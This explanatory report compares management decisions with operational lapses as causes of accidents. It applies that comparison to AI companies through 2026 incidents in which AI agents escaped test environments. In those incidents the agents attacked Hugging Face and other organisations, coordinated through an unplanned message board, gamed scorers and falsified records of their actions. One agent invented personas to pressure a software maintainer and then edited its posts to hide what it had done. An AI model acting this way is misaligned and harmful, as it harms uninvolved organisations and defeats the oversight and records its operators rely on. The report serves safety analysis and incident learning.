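The Rogers Commission thought that NASA might have coped with the launch schedule if it had kept up the thorough procedures of the Apollo moon programme, but its safety programme had since become ineffective. An AI company could let its monitoring become ineffective in the same way. If each new model sets off slightly more alarms than the last and nothing terrible happens, staff may come to treat the alarms as normal, and executives may then approve a launch based on a reassuring summary.

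### Two failed handovers

At Sverdlovsk in 1979 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, one shift removed a part and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave a second-hand account of the Sverdlovsk accident in his memoirs. By his telling, workers at the military plant removed a clogged filter that kept anthrax spores from escaping through an exhaust pipe. They left a note, but the supervisor didn't record the removal in the official logbook. The next shift found nothing in the log and switched on the equipment, and spores blew over part of the city.

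This was a lapse, since nobody meant to run the plant without a filter. But the plant had anthrax to leak only because the Soviet Union had decided to break a treaty it had joined banning biological weapons. Both causes were necessary, as in the joint route (D × L × S). If the supervisor had made the log entry, the residents would have been safe that day, but the plant would have kept making anthrax and somebody could have made another mistake later. The state's decision therefore exposed the city to the risk of a leak for as long as the plant made anthrax. For illustration, if a plant has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, its chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

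On the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, the day crew removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night crew then started the pump, gas escaped and exploded, and the fires killed 167 people. A written permit system was supposed to prevent this. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen concluded that staff had knowingly disregarded the system and lacked the training needed to make it work.

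Elisabeth Paté-Cornell analysed the accident by working backwards from the physical events, such as the leak and the failure of the firefighting system, to the human decisions and actions that had made each event more likely, and then to the features of the company behind them. She found that the designers had put critical equipment too close together, that managers had given production too much priority over safety, and that financial pressure had led to poor inspection and maintenance. The failed handover was only one of many errors she identified, and it would probably have done much less damage if the platform's parts had been better separated.

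In *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell and Murphy (1996) drew on this study and two others to conclude that most severe industrial accidents involve human errors, and that these errors are generally rooted in management problems.

### A model of how management affects risk

Standard methods of risk analysis use the failure probabilities of a system's parts to calculate the probability that the whole system fails. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) argues that these methods concentrate on the physical system and don't explain why people make the errors that damage it. Its system-action-management (SAM) model adds a level for staff's actions, which change the probability that the system fails, and a level for management, which changes the probability of those actions.

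In its simplest form, the calculation is

P(F | m) = Σ P(a | m) × P(F | a).

Here F is a failure, m is a management choice, and a is an action staff might take. The risk under a given management choice is the probability of each action times the probability of failure after it, summed over all the actions.

Suppose engineers are supposed to check a sandbox before every test of a dangerous model. The table compares two schedules, using invented numbers.

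| | Ordinary schedule | Rushed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that engineers skip the check | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of an escape if they do the check | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of an escape if they skip it | 20% | 20% |
| Total chance of an escape | 1.95% | 8.6% |

Under the rushed schedule, the total probability of an escape is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. Returning to the ordinary schedule would cut this to 1.95%, a reduction of 77%. Ensuring that engineers never skip the check would cut it to 1%, a reduction of 88%. The two changes would prevent largely the same escapes, because the schedule affects the risk only through how often engineers skip the check.

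An investigator could truthfully blame the rushed schedule for most of the escapes, but an engineer could still get the whole 88% reduction by writing a program that blocks each test until somebody has done the check. Even if management causes the problem, the best place to fix it may be in operations. The operations view can therefore be right that security work is worthwhile even if management decisions lead to the lapses, provided managers leave the program switched on when a deadline approaches.

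The SAM model is hard to apply because someone has to estimate how much a tight budget changes what people do. Paté-Cornell's earlier article, *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, gives only "coarse estimates" of the benefits of changing an organisation.

Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, calculated that only about 5% of the probability of failure in steel-framed offshore oil platforms came from loads much higher than the designers had planned for, such as the wave from an extraordinary storm. The other 95% or so can include anything from a bad weld to an inadequate budget, so it shouldn't all be attributed to management. But they also found that better design reviews would improve safety more efficiently than strengthening the structure.

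No comparable calculation exists for AI companies, and borrowing a percentage from another industry would be wrong. The US National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* criticises a study of oil shipping in Alaska for assuming that human error causes 80% of risk and technical failure 20%. The proportions vary widely between systems and types of accident. For example, the crew's skill may account for most of the risk to a ship in calm waters, but a ship in stormy waters may be in danger even with an excellent crew.

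### Anthropic's backlog in spring 2026

The backlog of unvetted training environments at Anthropic is the best-documented AI example of pace leading to lapses. The company noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and from then on it built tools to catch reward hacking. By spring 2026, automated tools reviewed every training environment before and during use, but a person had to make the final judgement on each one the tools flagged, and staff couldn't keep up.

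A backlog like this grows even if everybody works hard. If the tools flag 100 environments a week and reviewers can examine 80 properly, 200 are waiting after ten weeks. The reviewers then have to delay training or review less closely. Haste may explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings, although the company hasn't said so.

Anthropic traced its accidental training on models' written reasoning to several misconfigurations, and in the process found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. This is close to what Reason meant by a latent condition. Probably nobody chose to make the code messy, and each shortcut may have seemed harmless.

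In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt their underlying software, made every environment conform to a specification, and required staff to have each repaired environment recertified before using it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Their faults ranged from openings for reward hacking to tasks that didn't work, so fewer than 10% may have been dangerous. But Hacker-Opus became dangerous after training on flawed environments, so even a small share of such environments is a concern.

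Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

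How fast to train a model is a scaling decision, so these lapses resulted at least partly from one. Anthropic's leaders could have slowed the supply of new environments or hired more reviewers before the backlog built up. When they did slow down, staff found and fixed many of the faults. That is good evidence that the leaders could influence the number of lapses, though nobody can know how many there would have been at a slower pace from the start. Some lapses also happen without any rush, such as OpenAI's flipped reward sign in 2019, which came from an ordinary code cleanup.

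Anthropic acknowledges that its large effort in the spring also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. In the incidents it reported in July, somebody had left internet access open by mistake in an outside company's test environment, and Anthropic had been relying mainly on that environment being set up correctly. These incidents are harder to blame on a general neglect of security, because they came after the company had put 150 more people to work on security and related problems. A critic could reply that leaders decide where to send the extra people, and that these leaders forgot about outside testers.

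### How far back to trace a cause

The critic could give the same reply about almost any lapse, which is a reason to be wary of it. Suppose an engineer skipped a check because a manager had cut the schedule. The manager cut it because the board wanted to launch early, the board was worried about a rival, and no government had stopped the rival. An investigator could call any of these the root cause. The National Academies similarly object to assigning human error a fixed share of failures, because with enough digging virtually every failure can be traced to somebody's decision, and knowing this doesn't help anyone choose between safety measures.

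Larouzee and Le Coze report Reason's observation that a deeper investigation will pay more attention to latent factors. Reason also accepted that every system has some latent failures, even those that haven't had an accident. If investigators visited a company after a disaster and found a tight budget, unclear responsibilities and a neglected backlog, they would still need to know whether safer companies had the same problems.

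In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason suggested that the focus on causes remote from the accident in time and place might have gone too far, though he had done more than almost anyone to promote it. Such causes are often very general. For example, competition between AI companies affects all of them all the time, so it can't explain why one company's sandbox failed on a particular day.

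Investigators may also stop at a particular cause because it suits their interests. *Accident investigation* (2012), an article on methods for finding root causes, discusses the self-interest of the people in charge of an analysis. Soviet officials had an interest in blaming the night shift at Chernobyl. An AI company facing a lawsuit may prefer to focus on a misconfigured server, while employees who want to slow the industry down may prefer to focus on executives.

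The IAEA's advisers changed their verdict on Chernobyl because they had new information, as well as because they looked further back for causes. The Soviet delegation hadn't told the 1986 meeting about the flaw in the control rods, and the advisers wrote that their first report would have been different if it had. Fixing the flaw would have made the shutdown safer whoever was on duty. A remote cause deserves this much weight when investigators can name a change that people could have made at the time and explain how it would have reduced the risk. Anthropic's freeze on new environments meets this standard, but "competitive culture" meets it only if someone can say what the company should have done differently.

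Comparing companies that have had many accidents with similar ones that have had few also avoids the problem, because the investigator doesn't have to choose where to stop. Reason cites a 1983 review of such studies, which found that top management's concern with safety best distinguished the safer companies, followed by a good system for collecting and using safety information. This is some of the best evidence that managers affect how often lapses happen, though it comes from ordinary industrial companies and may not apply to rare catastrophes.

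Management decisions can cause operational lapses, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears that release and scaling decisions are the main source of catastrophic AI risk. Managers who care about safety may build the same dangerous system as everyone else and run it better. If Anthropic had hired enough reviewers to keep up with its new environments, it would have had fewer lapses but still trained the same model, which Perrow would consider the problem.

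## The 2026 escapes from AI test environments

Incidents in the summer of 2026 provided direct evidence of how an AI company might fail, whereas accidents at reactors and on oil platforms offer only analogies. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations, or tried to, during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work to find out what the models could do without them. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they are useful evidence because the testers kept detailed records of what the agents did and later published much of what their staff had known at the time.

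### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The trouble at OpenAI began in training, weeks before the hacking tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May the company unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it couldn't reach. While looking for a way round the block, it saved a file on an internal service that supplied software to the agents. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, turning the service into a message board, which OpenAI had never planned.

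| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team noticed the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service during a hacking test | Investigated an alert, then advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used |
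| 7–8 July | Found a new route to the internet and set up a new message board | Resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21–25 July | | Disclosed the incident, shut down the main model and stopped training it |

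On 27 June, responders linked the alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. They saw that its agents were using the service to exchange messages and get further into the network, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or its significance. The repairs of 5 and 6 July addressed a software flaw but not the agents' behaviour. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

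By the test set out earlier, most of this was an operational lapse, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and failed. Staff investigated both alerts, but those on call in June probably had little guidance, because OpenAI began writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test only afterwards. The company had also chosen where to put safeguards, concentrating its monitoring of models' written reasoning on coding agents and giving less attention to research tests.

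The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after running their first commands at Hugging Face. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after their activity in its own research systems set off an alert on 19 July. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that some matched passwords stolen in the attack.

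### How training contributed

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to keep going for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The training software had also rewarded agents for breaking the rules. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program by observing how it responded to inputs. The agent found a way to reach the original program and copied it, and the software rewarded the agent. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

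The unplanned message board and the internet access were available during part of the model's training. OpenAI had failed to correct this lapse in May, and it may have helped teach the model to do what it did in July. This makes the operational failure harder to separate from the misalignment, because the failure could have produced the misalignment.

OpenAI also tested what might have stopped the agents. In preliminary experiments, the agents attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they were given the standing instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use for their coding agents. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

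### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had used the main message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

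OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR's investigators found that their main motive was to learn how the scoring software worked. Each agent had to obtain a secret string of text, called a flag, to prove that it had exploited a particular flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. They didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

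OpenAI had never set up such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had the answers and attacked another company to hide how they had got them, whereas an agent that only sought answers might have stopped once it had them.

The agents had instructions to exploit only the specified flaw, and they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so confusion about the rules can explain little of their behaviour. They joined in because it seemed useful to the group. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

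The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had falsified the record of their actions. All were small tests, and the agents' preparations were still visible. The two statements may refer to different logs, but METR's finding means investigators can't assume such transcripts are complete and accurate.

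OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover the first messages in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, how the behaviour arose in training, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The 27 June alert fell within those dates, but METR wasn't assessing how staff handled it. OpenAI is therefore the only source on what its staff knew and why the tests continued, which is the most important evidence on the operations view.

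The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

Most of the reasons to question METR's independence come from its own disclosures. OpenAI selected the data, could remove any non-public information, allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions.

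This is a good reason to be cautious about what METR left out or played down, but a weaker reason to doubt the main numbers, which are unfavorable to OpenAI. The investigators also checked a random sample of 100 messages against the transcripts and concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. It found signs of trouble and stopped all its hacking tests that day. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

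All the incidents happened in exercises that Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, had built for Anthropic. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left access open.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it attacked that company and took data.
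- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public site from which programmers download code. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The newest model had also stopped on its own, which suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

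### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as both a failure of operational security and a problem with the models. In September, it published a much longer assessment that named two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

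Much of the new evidence came from reruns. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the recorded incident, sometimes after changing what it had just seen, and counted how often it did the same thing. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
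|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the limits of the task just before its next step | It stopped in 90% |
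| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Nothing, starting where it had originally stopped | It backed off within ten steps in 5.5% |
| Research model | Made its reasoning begin by stating that the target was real | It backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | It acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in about 23%, almost always only by reading information |
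| Opus 4.7 | Added a direct instruction that access was prohibited | It never acted |

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real when it was not carrying out an attack. Anthropic showed each piece of information from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only about 1% of the time.

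The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to have been lucky. If it had continued, it might still have stopped later. With an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, its chance of stopping within 100 steps would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. The chance would be lower if a model that continues once is likely to keep going, and Anthropic doesn't know which is true.

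Opus 4.7 behaved differently from the other two. Its reasoning described the target as a real company, but it assumed that attacking the company was part of the exercise. Making the company look more real did not change its behavior, but making it clear that access was forbidden did. A better prompt might well have prevented that incident.

Reruns are imperfect evidence. Each starts from a record of the model's earlier actions, so the model may be continuing a pattern it wouldn't have begun afresh. In the longer reruns, another AI model also had to invent the computer systems' responses. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak signs that it had doubts it didn't express. There is strong evidence that the model's reasoning was biased, but not that it knowingly deceived anyone.

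The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found while collecting material for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a setup error kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times and meanwhile broke into an outside party's system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

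This one fits the operations view best of the four, because a working stop command might have prevented it. But the model almost never considered whether it might be attacking someone uninvolved in the exercise.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The new evidence therefore showed that the incidents required both an operational cause and an alignment cause, as in the joint route described earlier.

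### The training Anthropic left out of Mythos 5

A release decision may have been one cause of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, and only the first practised on a few kinds of task designed to teach it limits. Some of these tasks, for example, were impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

Anthropic had weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

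A later experiment gives some support for this. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a halfway point with a broader set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. But the broader set differed from what Anthropic had left out, so the experiment doesn't show how the first version would have behaved in the incident.

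This is among the summer's best evidence for the decision view. Anthropic compared two models, saw a small warning sign in one, and chose that model because people preferred using it. Nobody at the company failed to carry out a plan. But Anthropic could have made the same choice without harming anyone outside the company if the test environment had been sealed.

### An internet connection that AISI chose to allow

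In the UK incident, the agents already had internet access, so they didn't escape. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given them access because a human attacker would have it. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. After somebody challenged the agent in public, it also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

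Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of its total of 43 (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of its total of 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. All the models had internet access, so this is evidence that their training mattered. However, the numbers are small and the runs weren't independent. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

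Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Allowing internet access was a release decision. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July had also been a warning, days before the agents acted between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, but didn't publish its findings about Mythos 5 until 30 July.

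AISI's staff received an alert about unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran.

### The 44 incidents METR had already collected

Milder warnings had been public since spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For that assessment, METR gathered examples of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions and listed 44 of them in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

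In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that might have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied". That condition mattered at OpenAI in July, where the monitoring that might have caught the agents mostly covered other work.

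The list can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's models are worst. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published documents and three from OpenAI's, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. The other two came anonymously from companies that took part in the assessment, and METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or withheld.

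### Which single change would have prevented each incident

The table considers four changes, one at a time, with everything else as it was. The answers are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Incident | A sealed sandbox | A heeded alert | Different training | Not running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, but it would have had to withstand flaws nobody knew about | Probably, if the tests had stayed off | Probably | Yes |
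| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | There was no alert | Possibly | Yes |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes | There was no alert | Possibly, though a clearer prompt might have been enough | Yes |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes | There was no alert | Possibly | Yes |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Yes | There was no alert | Unclear | Yes |
| AISI | Yes, but AISI had chosen to allow access | Too late, since the alert came after the actions | Probably in most runs | Yes |

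The incidents only partly support the operations view. A sealed sandbox would have prevented all of them, but only Anthropic's cases were simple mistakes that a careful check would have found. AISI would have had to make a different decision. OpenAI thought its sandbox was secure, but the agents got out through flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about. Careful staff could have built a stronger sandbox, but couldn't have been sure it would hold against the next model.

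At OpenAI, heeding the alerts would have been easier. Staff would have had to keep the hacking tests paused until they understood why the agents were sending each other messages. Ending only the run of 27 June wouldn't have prevented the attack, which came from runs that began on or after 7 July. OpenAI had at least two good opportunities to pause the tests, and a delay of a few weeks would have been minor compared with what followed. Anthropic had no such opportunity, although it might have prevented the later incidents if anyone had noticed the one in January.

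The evidence on training comes mostly from simulations. When Anthropic recreated an impossible exercise like the one Mythos 5 had faced, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Better training therefore seems to prevent many such attacks, but developers can't yet rely on it to prevent all of them. The newer models misbehaved only when their reasoning described the environment as fake, so they could misbehave less often in the real world.

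Not running the model would have prevented every escape, but that is little evidence that the decision to run it was an important cause, since an escape requires a running model just as a car crash requires a car. Companies also run these tests to find out whether a model is safe to release, so leaders who cancelled them but kept training would have less information for their next decision. It would have been more useful to delay the tests until somebody had checked the environment, or not to train a model that was so persistent and so capable at hacking.

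The incidents support the operations view that avoiding operational lapses is an easy way to prevent this kind of accident. They don't show that lapses were the main cause, because in most cases a better-trained model would probably have done less harm after the same lapse.

### From these incidents to a catastrophe

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how much catastrophic risk comes from operational lapses. All of them happened in hacking tests, where staff deliberately remove safeguards and rely on containment, so failures will usually look like failures of containment. Incidents caused by a company knowingly releasing a model it couldn't control wouldn't appear in this sample, however likely they were.

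The agents also had narrow aims. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond completing the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. OpenAI's agents did cooperate and falsify records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Activity on their message board fell sharply when many of the runs ended on 12 July, whereas Cotra's route to a takeover requires agents that keep going after their tasks are over.

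That is less reassuring than it sounds, because later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control of the software service. AISI's later agents likewise picked up accounts that an earlier one had created. A series of agents, each working only on its own task, could therefore keep a break-in going without any of them planning to.

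The incidents also suggest that a company might notice a more dangerous escape too late. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it had ended, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. These delays did limited damage because the agents were trying to get test scores. If an agent were trying to copy itself to other computers, or a person were using one to attack a power grid, a week could be long enough for the harm to become irreversible. We can't tell from these incidents how likely either case is.

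### Pauses, new rules and outside investigators

OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and models derived from it on 25 July, and put the weights in restricted storage. Four days later, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious warning about a model's behaviour is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

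Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still awaited human review. The company asked outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. It also told them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

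These changes are mostly operational, but Anthropic also changed how it makes one kind of decision, writing that it would no longer accept the kind of compromise between alignment and usability it had made with Mythos 5. Outsiders will find that promise harder to check than a sealed sandbox, because they seldom see the model versions a company rejects.

Outside investigators may help with this. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. METR, a small organisation that depends on the goodwill of the companies it studies, would then have investigated all three cases, so it matters a great deal whether it can publish findings those companies dislike.

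## How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI took 23 days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Such a delay matters more when AI systems are improving quickly. Leaders then have fewer chances to correct a bad decision, and a lapse can do more damage before anyone fixes it.

### Slow and fast takeoff

According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even that would be dramatic, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one growing at 3% a year takes more than 23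 years to double.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. People who expect a fast takeoff often point to evolution. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite fairly modest differences between their brains, so a small improvement might make an AI much more capable too. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies aim directly at useful abilities. In "Arguments about fast takeoff", he suggested that the two sides mostly disagree about how useful the weaker systems that come first will be.

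Critics of his definition point out that people could lose control of AI before the economy speeds up. A 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy avoided this problem by using the time AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. AI research is the most important of those tasks for comparing decisions with lapses.

### When AI does the research

Better AI software could do AI research faster, which would produce even better software, without any new chips. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of the process depend on a single number:

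r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of the inputs to research.

If r is 2, doubling all the research effort so far makes the software four times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort it puts in each month rises in proportion to the software's efficiency. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months:

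- **With r = 2**, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, and the first four take about 15 months.
- **With r = 0.5**, each takes twice as long as the last, and the first four take seven and a half years.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Researchers estimate r from past progress, which can mislead them because some algorithms work better with more computing power. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much computing power as in 2025. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 computing power to match that model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 level of computing power, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Correcting for this difference would lower an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the prediction from an explosion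 to a slowdown. Davidson guesses that companies measure their gains every few months, which would make the error much smaller, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Progress may also depend on things other than clever algorithms, such as data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help select and clean data, but it may not be able to replace every outside source of data. The experiments used about a ten-millionth of the computing power of a large modern training run and didn't cover reinforcement learning.

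### Whether the loop has started

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models' ratings to decide who had led it. The estimate measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The share's rapid growth is more striking than its level, but the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over.

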